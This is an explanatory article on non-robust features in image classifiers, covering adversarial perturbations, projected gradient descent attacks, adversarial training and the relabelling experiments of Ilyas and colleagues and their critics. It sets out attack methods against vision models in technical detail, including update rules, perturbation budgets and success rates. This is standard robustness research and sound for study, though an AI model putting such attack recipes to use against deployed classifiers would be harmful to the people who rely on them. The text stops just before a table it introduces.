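# Non-robust features in image classifiers: what adversarial images reveal about the patterns models see

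## How a picture of a dog comes to be classified as a cat

Non-robust features are patterns in images that help a classifier (a program that sorts images into categories) get the right answer, but that can be destroyed or reversed by a change too small for people to notice. The idea comes from research on adversarial perturbations, which are small changes to an image, computed to make a classifier give a wrong answer. If a classifier correctly labels a photograph of a dog, someone with access to its internals can change the pixels so slightly that people still see the same dog, but the classifier now answers "cat". Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, reported this effect in deep neural networks and found such a perturbation for every image they tried. In one demonstration, a network classified a set of unrelated photographs as "ostrich" after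 they were perturbed.

For some years, most researchers considered this kind of misclassification a malfunction. In 2019, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues trained a new classifier on perturbed pictures with the wrong labels and found that it could recognise ordinary photographs. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* concluded from this result that the perturbations carry patterns from real images. Researchers still disagree about that conclusion, and much of the disagreement concerns how the perturbed picture of the dog is produced.

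### What the classifier computes

An image classifier receives a photograph as a list of numbers. Many of the experiments use CIFAR-10, a dataset of 32 × 32 pixel colour images in ten classes of animals and vehicles, including dogs and cats. Each pixel has a red, a green and a blue value, so one image is 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 numbers. ImageNet, the other main dataset, has larger photographs and 1,000 classes.

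These classifiers are neural networks. In *Mathematical theory of deep learning*, Petersen and Zech (2025) describe the basic unit, the neuron, as a small function that multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the results and a constant, and passes the sum through a fixed "activation function" (a common one replaces negative numbers with zero). Neurons are arranged in layers, and the outputs of one layer are the inputs of the next. The last layer produces one score per class, and a final formula turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one. The dog photograph might get 0.97 for "dog" and 0.02 for "cat".

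Training sets the network's weights. A loss function measures how badly the probabilities miss the correct label, and the gradient of the loss gives the direction and rate at which the loss changes as each weight changes. The training program uses the gradient to adjust all the weights slightly to reduce the loss, then repeats this over many images. A network trained only in this way, on ordinary images, is a standard classifier.

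Making a perturbation uses the same calculus as training, but the weights stay fixed and the pixels change. Any change to the image, such as a little more red in one pixel, slightly shifts the output probabilities (Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues, *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, 2023). The gradient of the "cat" score with respect to the image is a list of 3,072 numbers, one for each pixel value. A number is positive if raising that value raises the score and negative if lowering it does, and its size gives the strength of the effect. Lecture slides from the University of Oslo (2021) describe the attack as a loop that computes this gradient, adds a small multiple of it to the image, and repeats until "cat" has the highest score. Here "cat" is the target class, the wrong label that the perturbation is designed to produce. An untargeted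 attack succeeds with any wrong label.

The direction of a perturbation matters far more than its size. Szegedy and colleagues added random noise to images of handwritten digits until people could hardly read them, and about half the digits still got the right label. Perturbations around one sixteenth as strong, computed against a particular network, reduced that network's accuracy to zero.

### Budgets and projected gradient descent

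Without a limit, the loop could change the photograph beyond recognition. Researchers therefore cap the size of the change at a perturbation budget, written ε, and measure the change in one of two ways.

An L∞ budget separately limits how much each pixel value can change. For CIFAR-10, the limit is usually 8/255, which means each red, green or blue value can change by at most 8 on a scale of 0 to 255, or about 3% of the range. All 3,072 values in an image can change by that much at once.

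An L2 budget limits the total length of the change, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to each value. Ilyas and colleagues used an L2 budget of 0.5 for their perturbed CIFAR-10 images, with pixel values rescaled to run from 0 to 1. Spread evenly over the image, that allows each value to change by about 0.009, or a little over 2 steps on the 0–255 scale. The same budget would also allow one value to change by half its range if all the others stayed the same. A perturbation that changes every value by the full L∞ budget of 8/255 has an L2 length of about 1.74.

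The standard way of spending the budget is projected gradient descent, or PGD. For the dog it amounts to repeating one line:

$$x_{t+1} = \Pi_\varepsilon\big(x_t - \alpha \cdot \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(x_t, \text{cat}))\big)$$

Here $x_t$ is the picture after $t$ steps and $L(x_t, \text{cat})$ is the network's loss if the right answer were "cat". Lowering that loss makes "cat" more probable. The sign function keeps only the sign of each gradient entry, so every pixel value moves up or down by the same step size $\alpha$. The projection $\Pi_\varepsilon$ then moves any value outside the budget back to the nearest limit.

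*Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too* (Nakkiran, 2019) used ten steps of 2/255 within a budget of 8/255. Suppose one green value in the dog's ear starts at 120, and the gradient keeps pointing upwards. The value goes to 122, 124, 126 and 128. A fifth step would take it to 130, 10 above the start, so the projection returns it to 128. If the gradient at that value later changes sign, as it may once the other pixels have changed, the next step lowers it to 126. The other 3,071 values are updated in the same way at the same time. With these settings, 99.6% of Nakkiran's attacks made the targeted network predict the intended class. For an L2 budget, each step follows the gradient itself, scaled to a fixed length, and the projection scales down the whole perturbation whenever it exceeds the budget.

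PGD is a search, so it can miss more damaging perturbations. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) checked for this by restarting it from 100,000 random points around each of ten images, five from each of two datasets. The runs ended at many different perturbations, but with very similar losses. Mądry and colleagues took this as evidence that no other gradient-based attack would do much better, though it doesn't rule out an isolated perturbation with a much higher loss that such attacks would miss.

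### Training against the attack

The obvious remedy is to add perturbed images of dogs, labelled "dog", to the training set. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, did this for handwritten digits with a fast attack that takes a single gradient-sign step, and cut the error rate on such attacks from 89.4% to 17.9%. But Mądry and colleagues found that, when larger perturbations were allowed, networks trained this way adapted to the one-step attack and had no resistance to the multi-step attack PGD.

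Their own version, now the usual meaning of adversarial training, runs PGD afresh on the training images as the network changes. They wrote the aim as a problem with two nested parts:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\delta \in S} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\Big]$$

The inner part searches the set $S$ of allowed perturbations for the $\delta$ that most increases the loss on image $x$ with true label $y$. The outer part adjusts the weights $\theta$ to reduce this worst-case loss, averaged over the data. In practice, training alternates between attacking the current network and updating its weights on the attacked images, which produces a robust classifier.

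Adversarial training makes a network only partly robust, and it lowers accuracy on ordinary images. Mądry and colleagues trained a network on CIFAR-10 with a budget of 8/255 and seven PGD steps per training image. It classified 87.3% of ordinary test images correctly, compared with 95.2% for the same design with standard training. Under a 20-step attack, it classified 45.8% correctly. Small networks trained this way gave every image the same label. Later work has improved on these 2017 figures, but adversarial training remains the usual way to make a classifier rely less on non-robust features, or not at all.

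### Early explanations and the problem of transfer

An early guess was that the perturbations exploit overfitting. A network has many adjustable weights and is trained on a limited number of images, so it may fit those images and behave arbitrarily on inputs between them. Szegedy and colleagues suggested that the errors lie in low-probability "pockets" that a test set almost never hits, even though one lies close to nearly every image. If so, the perturbed dog is classified as "cat" by accident, and a network trained from different random starting weights would have its pockets in different places.

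Their own experiments had already produced evidence against that last part. They divided the 60,000 training images of MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, into two halves and trained separate networks on each half. Then they perturbed test digits until a network from the first half got every one wrong, and tested a network from the second half on the same images. With perturbations just strong enough to fool the first network, the second misclassified only 5.9% of the images, compared with 2.4% for random noise of similar size. When they increased the perturbations by somewhat more than half, the second network's error rate rose to 43%, compared with 2.7% for noise of that strength.

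A perturbation computed for one classifier can also fool another, which is called transfer. The second classifier often gives the same wrong answer. In Nakkiran's CIFAR-10 experiments, a newly trained network chose the class the attack had aimed at in 52.1% of cases under the L∞ budget, and in 82.5% under a fairly generous L2 budget of 2.5. A forum essay, *Ironing Out the Squiggles*, explains why this is puzzling by comparing networks to ordinary software. A program thrown together to pass a set of tests will have bugs wherever the tests don't reach, but nobody would expect two such programs, written separately, to have the same bugs. Likewise, if each network's flaws were merely random, we wouldn't expect a second network to label the perturbed dog "cat" as well.

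In *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples*, Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues (2017) measured the distance between two networks' decision boundaries, where their answers change. Starting from a digit and moving in an adversarial direction, they reached the first network's boundary after an average distance of 1.64. The second network's boundary was 0.32 from the first. A perturbation a fifth larger than needed to fool the first network will therefore often fool both, which probably explains why scaling up perturbations made such a difference for Szegedy and colleagues.

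Transfer has limits. *Are Accuracy and Robustness Correlated?* (2016) reported that the smallest effective perturbations transfer between ImageNet networks less often than the MNIST work had suggested, and Tramèr and colleagues built a variant of MNIST on which perturbations fail to transfer between two simple types of model. *Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (2025) found that attacks on the pixels transfer readily between image classifiers, but attacks on a network's internal activations mostly don't. That fits the idea that transfer depends on something in the images, since separately trained networks take the same pixels as input but arrange their internal activations differently.

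Goodfellow and colleagues attributed adversarial examples to excessive linearity, which could explain why they transfer between networks. Networks add up weighted inputs, so many tiny changes can produce a large change in the sum. If each of $n$ inputs moves by $\varepsilon$ in the direction that increases the sum, and the weights have average size $m$, the sum grows by $\varepsilon m n$. For a CIFAR-10 image and a budget of 8/255, that is about $96m$, as much as switching 96 pixel values of average weight from zero to full brightness. Random noise has no such effect because its contributions largely cancel. Goodfellow and colleagues also proposed that networks trained on the same task all resemble the same simple linear classifier, and so share its weak directions. To test this, they took perturbed digits that both a deep network and a simple linear one got wrong, and found that the two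 gave the same wrong answer 84.6% of the time. A third model, built to behave much less linearly, matched the deep network in 54.3% of their shared errors. Linearity therefore seems to be a large part of the explanation, though Goodfellow and colleagues conceded that it left some shared mistakes unexplained.

Others looked to the geometry of high-dimensional spaces. In *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018) trained networks to tell apart points on two concentric spheres, of radius 1 and 1.3, in 500 dimensions. One network made no mistakes on 20 million random points, yet a search found errors at an average distance of 0.18 from points on the inner sphere. For comparison, the closest two of 10,000 random points on that sphere were 1.25 apart. Gilmer and colleagues also proved that if any model misclassifies 1% of the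 inner sphere, the average point on that sphere is at most about 0.1 from an error, however the errors are arranged.

The weak point of the argument is that photographs don't form a sphere. Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, found that real image classes occupy much smaller regions than such theorems usually assume. Even so, attacks became easier as they raised the resolution of the same images, and causing an error toward a chosen class was only a little harder than causing any error at all. Dimension evidently matters, but they leave open whether the cause lies in geometry and data or in the design of the networks. Even where the theorems hold, they show only that some misclassified image lies near the picture of the dog, not why separately trained networks should agree that it is a cat.

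### Is there anything of a cat in the picture?

Ilyas and colleagues argue that the perturbation adds faint patterns to the dog picture that do accompany cats in photographs, and that different networks respond similarly because they have learned the same patterns. Nakkiran shows that a perturbation can also exploit the flaws of a single network, in which case it contains no cat patterns for another network to learn. Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, examine how the network represents features. It has more features than dimensions, so the features overlap, and small changes to many unrelated ones can add up to "cat". According to *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023), the patterns are shortcuts specific to training on labelled images and are largely useless to networks that learn in other ways.

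## The view that the perturbation carries real patterns from the data

Ilyas and colleagues start from the premise that training rewards only accuracy, so a network learns any pattern in the pixels that predicts the label. People recognise a cat by its ears and tail, but a network can use a faint texture found in most photographs of cats just as readily, provided the texture predicts the label equally well.

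This view can explain why a classifier labels a perturbed photograph of a dog "cat" only if photographs contain such patterns and standard classifiers rely on them. Testing this requires a definition of "pattern" that doesn't depend on what people can see.

### Useful, robust and non-robust features

Take just two classes, with the label $y = +1$ for cats and $y = -1$ for dogs. A feature is any function $f$ that turns an image $x$ into a single number, such as a score for how furry the animal looks. To make features comparable, Ilyas and colleagues rescale each one so that it has mean 0 and variance 1 over the dataset. The usefulness of a feature is then

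$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\big[\,y\cdot f(x)\,\big],$$

the average of the label times the feature. It is positive if cats tend to get positive values and dogs negative ones, zero if the feature is unrelated to the label, and at most 1. (If it comes out negative, $-f$ is the useful feature.)

Robust usefulness is the same average after the worst allowed perturbation of every image:

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\inf_{\delta\in\Delta(x)} y\cdot f(x+\delta)\Big].$$

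Here $\Delta(x)$ is the set of perturbations within the budget, and "inf" (infimum) means the lowest value of $y\cdot f$ under any of them. This measure is still positive for a robust feature but negative for a useful, non-robust one.

Suppose an image has 10,000 pixels with one brightness value each. The brightness of each pixel averages 0.04 in cat pictures and −0.04 in dog pictures, and within each class it varies independently with a standard deviation of 1. The sign of a single pixel's brightness matches the label only 51.6% of the time, so one pixel is almost useless for telling cats from dogs. But the average over all 10,000 pixels has a standard deviation of only 0.01. Its expected value for each class is therefore four standard deviations from zero, and its sign gives the right label 99.997% of the time.

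Now an attacker shifts every pixel by 0.08 towards the other class. Each shift is less than a tenth of a pixel's normal variation, but they all push the same way. The average for a cat picture falls from about 0.04 to about −0.04, and nearly every answer is wrong. When the feature is scaled to unit variance, its usefulness falls from about +0.97 to −0.97. The small shifts add up as Goodfellow and colleagues described for linear models, except that here the attacker moves along a direction in which cats and dogs really differ.

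By comparison, a single feature that equals $y$ 95% of the time and $-y$ otherwise has a usefulness of 0.95 − 0.05 = 0.90. If the attacker shifts it by the same 0.08, its usefulness falls to 0.82, but the shift never changes its sign, so it still gives the right answer 95% of the time. This feature is robust, but it is less useful than the pixel average on ordinary images. A classifier that combined the two in the statistically best way would give the pixel average about eleven times as much weight on a typical image, so the attack on the average would decide the answer.

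Whether a feature counts as robust depends on the budget. If the attacker could shift each pixel by only 0.02, the pixel average would keep a usefulness of 0.49 and count as robust. It would become non-robust once the allowed shift exceeded 0.04.

*Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (2018), on which Ilyas and colleagues loosely based their framework, found a similar division in real data. On handwritten digits, a standard classifier gave weight even to pixels very weakly correlated with the label, while an adversarially trained one used only a few strongly correlated pixels. Beyond a certain point, giving a standard classifier more of the weakly correlated pixels raised its accuracy and lowered its robustness. The paper also notes that some weak correlations could be noise when the number of training images is limited.

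*Adversarial Training Can Provably Improve Robustness* (2024) studies artificial data in which robust features are sparse and non-robust features are weak but dense. It proves that standard training on this data mainly learns the non-robust features, whereas adversarial training suppresses them. The proof assumes that the data has this structure, so it can't establish that photographs do.

A conference reviewer of the paper by Ilyas and colleagues worried that judging features one at a time would miss combinations. If the classes are two concentric circles, neither coordinate of a point is useful alone, but the point's distance from the centre separates the classes perfectly. The paper's definition covers that case because the distance is also a function of the input, and therefore a feature. But the definition is so broad that almost anything counts as a feature, including a classifier's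 own estimate that the picture shows a cat.

### Relabelling the pictures

*Discussion and Author Responses* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2019), a reply to critics, describes two possible worlds. In World 1, the attacker pushes images along a direction that affects the classifier's output but has nothing to do with real cats and dogs. In World 2, the direction is useful for classifying real images. In both worlds, the original classifier labels a perturbed dog image as a cat. But a new classifier trained only on perturbed images could do well on ordinary photographs in World 2, while in World 1 it would do badly because it would have learned a meaningless pattern.

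Ilyas and colleagues started with a ResNet-50, a standard 50-layer classifier, trained on the ordinary CIFAR-10 pictures. For each training picture, they drew a target class at random, used 100 steps of PGD to alter the picture so that the network classified it as the target, and replaced the true label with the target class. In the resulting random-target dataset, a picture of a dog that the network classified as a cat was labelled "cat". The target was drawn from all ten classes, including the true one, so about one picture in ten kept its correct label, and a picture's visible content gave no information about its label.

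They then trained a new network from scratch on these pictures alone, in the standard way, and tested it on ordinary photographs with correct labels. They did the same with Restricted ImageNet, which groups part of ImageNet into nine broad classes such as "dog", "bird" and "insect". For these larger images, they used an L2 budget of 3. The table gives the test accuracies and those for the fixed-target dataset, in which each true class always gets the same wrong label.

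| Training pictures | CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, correctly labelled | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Random-target | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Fixed-target | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Guessing evenly among the classes would score 10% on CIFAR-10 and 11% on Restricted ImageNet. The second baseline is too low, though. Dogs account for 118 of the 203 ImageNet classes in Restricted ImageNet, so unless Ilyas and colleagues rebalanced the test set, a network could score about 58% by getting dogs right and everything else wrong. The random-target result of 87.9% is far above 58%, but the fixed-target result of 64.4% is not. CIFAR-10's classes are equal in size, so its results are easier to trust.

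### Why the fixed-target version is stricter

The random-target result has a loophole, because the new network might still be learning from robust features. Random labels remove any correlation between what a picture visibly shows and its label, but the attack can restore a little of it. Engstrom and colleagues give the example of a robust feature that is +1 for cats and −1 for dogs, which the attacker can shift by 0.1. After random relabelling, the feature has zero correlation with the label. The attack then shifts it towards each picture's new label, which makes the correlation slightly positive.

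The fixed-target dataset closes the loophole by making visible content misleading. Ilyas and colleagues numbered the ten CIFAR-10 classes and labelled each picture with the next class in the list, so every bird is labelled "cat", every cat "deer" and every dog "frog". In the two-class example, the robust feature has a correlation of −1 with the new label, and an attack that shifts the feature by 0.1 only raises the correlation to −0.9. A network that recognised birds by their wings would learn to call them cats, and it would get practically every bird wrong in the test. To score well, it has to ignore the wings and learn from the perturbation.

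The 43.7% score is therefore more impressive than it looks, because a network that relied on visible content would score close to zero here, well below the 10% for guessing. Ilyas and colleagues also found that the new network's answers matched the shifted labels, such as "cat" for an ordinary bird, on 16.2% of the test pictures. The network had evidently learned something from the visible content, but much less than from the perturbations.

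When Ilyas and colleagues built the fixed-target dataset with a robust classifier instead, the result reversed. The new network classified 5.8% of ordinary test pictures correctly and gave 65.5% the shifted label. A perturbation within the budget rarely changes a robust classifier's answer, so the attack added little that a new network could use. The network therefore learned to give the visible objects the shifted labels. With random targets, a network trained on the robust classifier's perturbed images classified 25.2% of ordinary test pictures correctly. This is well above chance, and a small correlation with robust features, of the kind just described, probably explains part of it.

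The fixed-target test also addresses a flaw in the definition. Gabriel Goh, who commented on the original paper, showed that a robust feature mixed with meaningless noise can qualify as non-robust. In one such mixture, the feature that matches the label 95% of the time is added to the average of 10,000 pixels unrelated to the label, scaled to the same variance. The mixture has a usefulness of 0.64, and a shift of 0.08 per pixel lowers its usefulness to about −5.1, even though the brittle part carries no information. If the perturbations only changed such noise, a network trained on the fixed-target dataset would connect the informative part with the wrong label and fail the test. The network passed, so the experiments support a stronger claim than the definition does.

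Researchers have tuned networks on the CIFAR-10 test set for years, so some patterns might work only there. Ilyas and colleagues therefore also used CIFAR-10.1, a newer test set of similar photographs. Networks trained on the random-target and fixed-target datasets scored 55% and 44% on it. Ordinary networks lose a predictable amount of accuracy on CIFAR-10.1, and both of these did better than that trend predicted. There would be no reason to expect this if the perturbations carried only accidents of the training set or the old test set.

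### Repetitions on other images

Other groups have found the same effect. Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, measured 62.0% with random targets and 33.4% with fixed ones on CIFAR-10. Kumano, Kera and Yamasaki (2024), in *Theoretical Understanding of Learning from Adversarial Perturbations*, used a different network and got 77.1% with random targets and 42.8% with fixed ones under an L2 budget, and 77.2% and 51.5% under an L∞ budget. Even perturbations confined to a few pixels gave 54.9% with random targets, but only 16.8% with fixed ones.

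The stricter test is less reliable on simpler images. On MNIST digits with an L∞ budget, Kumano and colleagues got 89.1% accuracy with random targets but 10.3% with fixed ones, which is no better than guessing. On Fashion-MNIST, a set of small grey pictures of clothing, accuracy was 61.4% and 22.9%. Even when a perturbation contains a learnable pattern, it seems that visible shapes indicating a different class can have more influence on the classifier.

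Kumano and colleagues also placed perturbations on random noise. This is the cleanest version of the experiment, because the new network never sees any part of a real picture. With an L2 budget, networks trained on these noise images recognised 27.9% of ordinary MNIST digits and 30.2% of Fashion-MNIST clothing, both above chance, but only 10.2% of CIFAR-10's colour photographs, which is chance level. Kumano and colleagues suggest that noise may differ too much from photographs for a network to learn anything transferable from it.

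In *Useful Nonrobust Features Are Ubiquitous in Biomedical Images*, Mouton, Rabe and colleagues (2026) repeated the random-target experiment on five sets of small medical images, from CT scans to tissue samples, and found accuracy well above chance on all of them. They used balanced accuracy, which gives each class equal weight however many images it has. The new network scored 59.2% on tissue samples, where guessing gives 11%, and 81.6% on chest X-rays, where guessing gives 50%. They didn't try fixed targets, so robust features may have contributed to these scores.

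Mouton and colleagues also estimated how much standard classifiers gain from non-robust features. On ordinary tissue images, a standard classifier scored 88.6% and an adversarially trained one 76.1%. Part of the difference may arise because adversarial training is harder, but it fits the idea that the patterns adversarial training discards had been helping. When they altered the test images with blur, noise, compression and similar changes, the standard classifier scored 24.9% and the robust one 45.8%. Networks trained only on non-robust features fell to slightly above chance on most of the altered sets. Non-robust features are useful for classifying new images from the same source, but much less so when the images' appearance changes.

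### Taking the non-robust features out

If standard training produces fragile networks because the photographs contain non-robust features, removing those features should make the networks less fragile. Ilyas and colleagues had no list of features to delete, so they used a robust classifier as a filter. A network's second-to-last layer turns a picture into a set of numbers, and the final layer computes the class scores from them. In their framework, these numbers are the features that the classifier uses.

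To make a "robustified" cat picture, Ilyas and colleagues recorded these numbers for a real photograph of a cat. They then took a randomly chosen training picture, perhaps of a truck, and altered its pixels over 1,000 steps until the robust classifier produced nearly the same numbers for it. They did not restrict the alterations to small ones, so the picture could change visibly. They labeled the result "cat". It had the features that the robust classifier uses for cats, and anything else in it came from the original picture and was unrelated to the label. As a control, they repeated the procedure with a standard classifier in place of the robust one. The pictures in this "non-robust dataset" still looked much like the originals.

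Standard training on each set gave these accuracies on ordinary CIFAR-10 test pictures, without an attack and under L2 attacks of two sizes:

| Training | No attack | ε = 0.25 | ε = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, ordinary pictures | 95.3% | 4.5% | 0.0% |
| Adversarial, ordinary pictures | 90.8% | 82.5% | 70.9% |
| Standard, robustified pictures | 85.4% | 48.2% | 21.9% |
| Standard, non-robust pictures (control) | 87.7% | 0.8% | 0.0% |

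The network trained on robustified pictures was trained without any adversarial attacks, yet it withstood the weaker attack almost half the time. The control shows that rewriting the pictures didn't produce this robustness by itself. It also shows that a network can learn from relabelled pictures, since one trained on trucks labelled "cat" classified 87.7% of ordinary pictures correctly. The results held when the new network had a different architecture from the filter, so the pictures didn't just contain a coded copy of the original network's weights. The robustness didn't depend on a weak attack either. When Ilyas and colleagues tried up to 2,500 PGD steps and a different loss function, accuracy fell by no more than two percentage points.

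Engstrom and colleagues use this result to argue against attributing fragility to a particular part of standard training, such as the type of network or the optimisation method. The same training method produced a fragile network from ordinary pictures and a partly robust one from robustified pictures.

Adversarial training produced a much more robust network than training on robustified pictures did. Ilyas and colleagues traced some of the gap to the difference between robustified and ordinary pictures. Under the weaker attack, the network trained on robustified pictures scored 77.3% on its own training pictures, 62.5% on new robustified pictures and 48.3% on ordinary ones. Crawford and colleagues offer a different explanation. When they repeated the experiment, the network trained on robustified pictures kept 42.2% accuracy under an L∞ attack of 3/255, but only 2.0% at 8/255, where adversarial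 training kept 61.6%. They then used this network as a filter, and the pictures it produced resembled those from a standard classifier. They conclude that the network had learned new non-robust features within the supposedly robust ones. In their view, a feature depends on both the dataset and how a network processes its input, so editing the pictures alone cannot permanently remove non-robust features.

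### Why separate networks make the same mistake

If perturbations transfer because separate networks have learned the same patterns, then a ResNet-50's perturbations should most often fool the architectures that are best at learning its patterns. Ilyas and colleagues tested this prediction. They trained five architectures on the fixed-target dataset from a ResNet-50 and measured each one's accuracy on ordinary photographs. Separately, they trained the same five architectures in the standard way and measured how often the ResNet-50's perturbations fooled them. The architectures that learned more from the perturbations were also fooled more often, even when a transfer counted as successful only if the second classifier chose the intended target class.

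Five points is a small sample, and networks of similar design might agree with one another for reasons unrelated to the photographs. Still, Engstrom and colleagues found that perturbations Nakkiran had designed not to transfer fall on the same trend line. New networks learn almost nothing from these perturbations.

### Vulnerability as a mismatch between two distances

Ilyas and colleagues also studied a case simple enough for exact theorems. It has two equally common classes, each following a multivariate Gaussian distribution, the many-dimensional form of a bell curve. The distributions have centres $\mu_*$ and $-\mu_*$ and the same covariance matrix $\Sigma_*$, which records how widely the points spread in each direction. Standard training estimates the centre $\mu$ and the covariance $\Sigma$, and the resulting classifier labels a new point $x$ by the sign of $x^\top\Sigma^{-1}\mu$.

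An attacker's L2 budget limits the ordinary length of a change. The classifier in effect measures the change relative to the spread of the data, using the Mahalanobis distance, so a short step counts as large in a direction where the data points hardly vary. In this model, non-robust features are directions in which the two measures differ.

Suppose the data have two dimensions. In the first, the two classes are centred at +1 and −1, each with a standard deviation of 1. In the second, they are centred at +0.1 and −0.1, each with a standard deviation of 0.02. The trained classifier computes $x_1 + 250x_2$ and is almost never wrong. The centres are about 2 apart, but a step of 0.104, almost all of it in the second dimension, moves a point from the centre of one class to the boundary. The attacker therefore moves the point only about a twentieth of the distance between the classes, but this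 is more than five standard deviations in the second dimension.

The first theorem measures the damage for an attacker who pays a penalty, with weight $C$, for larger perturbations. In $d$ dimensions, the attack raises the loss of the standard classifier by

$$\mathrm{tr}\Big[\big(I + (C\,\Sigma_* - I)^{-1}\big)^2\Big] - d,$$

where tr adds up the diagonal entries of a matrix and $I$ is the identity matrix. For a given total variance, this is smallest when the data spread equally in every direction. With $C = 2$ and a variance of 2 in each of two dimensions, for example, the increase is 1.56. With variances of 3.25 and 0.75, which have the same total, it is 8.40, and nearly all of that comes from the narrow dimension.

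According to the second theorem, adversarial training finds the right centres but deliberately overestimates the spread. For small budgets, the learned covariance is

$$\Sigma_r = \tfrac{1}{2}\Sigma_* + \tfrac{1}{\lambda} I + \sqrt{\tfrac{1}{\lambda}\Sigma_* + \tfrac{1}{4}\Sigma_*^2},$$

where $1/\lambda$ is zero without an attacker and grows with the budget. If $1/\lambda$ is 0.1 in the two-dimensional example, the variance of the narrow dimension goes from 0.0004 to about 0.107, while that of the wide one only goes from 1 to 1.19. The classifier becomes roughly $0.84x_1 + 0.94x_2$. An attacker now needs a step of about 0.74 instead of 0.104, but accuracy on ordinary points drops to about 87%, because the classifier has mostly given up a feature that was nearly perfect.

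A third theorem concerns the gradient, the direction in which a small change to the input affects the classifier most. In the worst case over possible class centres, adversarial training brings the gradient closer to the line between the centres. In the example, the angle between the gradient and this line shrinks from 84 degrees to under 43. Ilyas and colleagues offer this as a reason the gradients of robust image classifiers look more meaningful to people.

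The loss of accuracy isn't inevitable. Ilyas and colleagues describe another distribution in which a perfectly accurate and perfectly robust classifier exists, but standard training produces an accurate but fragile one. The conference reviewer who had raised the concentric circles also asked how far such a simple model could be generalised. The model has no layers, and photographs don't form two Gaussian clouds. The theorems do show that a classifier can be fragile without overfitting or any error in training, since the fragile classifier here has the correct centres and spread.

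### What a perturbation is made of, in simple networks

The Gaussian model has nothing to say about relabelling, which needs a theory of what a new network learns from perturbed pictures. Kumano and colleagues supplied one for networks with a single hidden layer and two classes, when the training images are almost at right angles to one another as lists of numbers. Such a network has a straight decision boundary, and the perturbation that crosses it most efficiently is

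$$\eta = \varepsilon\, y_{\text{target}}\,\frac{\sum_k \lambda_k y_k x_k}{\big\|\sum_k \lambda_k y_k x_k\big\|}.$$

Here $x_k$ are the training images, $y_k$ are their labels and $\lambda_k$ are positive weights. To push the dog picture towards "cat", the attacker adds a faint blend of every cat picture in the training set and subtracts a faint blend of every dog picture. The resulting perturbation looks like noise because thousands of pictures overlap in it.

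A new network trained on the relabelled pictures gets a decision boundary with two parts. One comes from the visible pictures with their wrong labels, and the other is the original network's boundary multiplied by $\varepsilon$. With random labels, the contributions of the visible pictures largely cancel as the number of pictures grows, while those of the perturbations keep adding up. The new network then agrees with the original on most test images, except those that closely resemble a few training pictures and have little in common with the rest. In this model, a larger budget $\varepsilon$ strengthens the part of the boundary that comes from the perturbations, which bears on how sensitive the relabelling results are to the budget.

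The requirement about right angles only allows perturbation budgets much smaller than those in real experiments. Kumano, Kera and Yamasaki (2024) removed it in *Wide Two-Layer Networks can Learn from Adversarial Perturbations*. Their proof covers any data distribution and ordinary one-step gradient attacks, and again a perturbation is roughly a weighted sum of the training images. The new network provably matches the original on inputs far enough from the boundary if the main terms governing the two networks' answers have the same sign. But the proof requires the number of neurons to grow with the square of the number of pixel values, so that the weights barely change during training. About 100 neurons were enough in experiments with artificial Gaussian data. Practical image classifiers have many layers and their weights change considerably, so the proof shows how relabelling can work but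 doesn't establish how it works in a ResNet-50.

These proofs also don't establish how general the information in a perturbation is. A blend of the training images contains whatever cats have in common, but also incidental details of those particular images. In the earlier of the two papers, Kumano and colleagues say they don't consider whether the features in perturbations are robust or non-robust.

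### What Ilyas and colleagues do not claim

The title *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* is broader than the paper's argument. Engstrom and colleagues list two claims they never meant to make.

They do not claim that every adversarial example comes from a useful feature. Overfitting and high-dimensional geometry can also produce them, and Engstrom and colleagues accept Nakkiran's perturbations as a real case of bugs. They argue that fixing such bugs won't be enough. As long as photographs contain useful non-robust features and training rewards only accuracy, even a classifier without bugs will learn some of these features, and an attacker can use them to fool it.

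These experiments also don't show that the dataset alone is responsible. A pattern in the photographs makes a network vulnerable only if the network learns it, and perhaps only certain architectures can learn some of the patterns. The robustified pictures show that changing only the data can change how robust a network becomes, so the data is part of the explanation. It is harder to say how large a part, because in all of these experiments a trained network determined what went into the pictures.

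## The view that the result comes from the first network, not the pictures

A trained network chose every pixel change in the relabelled pictures, so the new network may have learned about the first network and only incidentally about cats. Critics give two reasons for this suspicion. Some perturbations exploit faults that one network has and others lack, so an attack can succeed without using any pattern from the data. The relabelling experiment may also just be an indirect way of copying one network into another.

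### Perturbations that fool only one network

Nakkiran suspected that ordinary PGD mixes two things. An attack that turns a dog into an aeroplane will probably make the picture bluer, because aeroplanes usually appear against the sky. Blue is a real feature of aeroplane photographs, and a new network could learn from it. But part of the gradient may mean nothing outside the attacked network. To isolate that part, Nakkiran trained ten more networks from different random starting weights and changed the PGD step to

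$$x_{t+1} = \Pi_\varepsilon\Big(x_t - \alpha\Big(\nabla_x L(f, x_t, \text{cat}) + \tfrac{1}{10}\sum_{i=1}^{10}\nabla_x L(f_i, x_t, \text{dog})\Big)\Big).$$

The first gradient is the usual one, and following it downhill moves the attacked network $f$ towards "cat". The second is an average over the ten other networks $f_i$, and following it downhill keeps their output at "dog". If a change moves all eleven networks towards "cat", the two gradients point in opposite directions and largely cancel, which doesn't happen if the change affects only $f$.

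All the networks were ResNet-18s, smaller versions of the ResNet-50, trained on CIFAR-10. The table compares this attack with ordinary PGD. The last two columns show the new network's accuracy on ordinary test pictures, measured against the true labels and then against the shifted ones. These results come from repeating the fixed-target experiment, in which every dog gets the label "frog".

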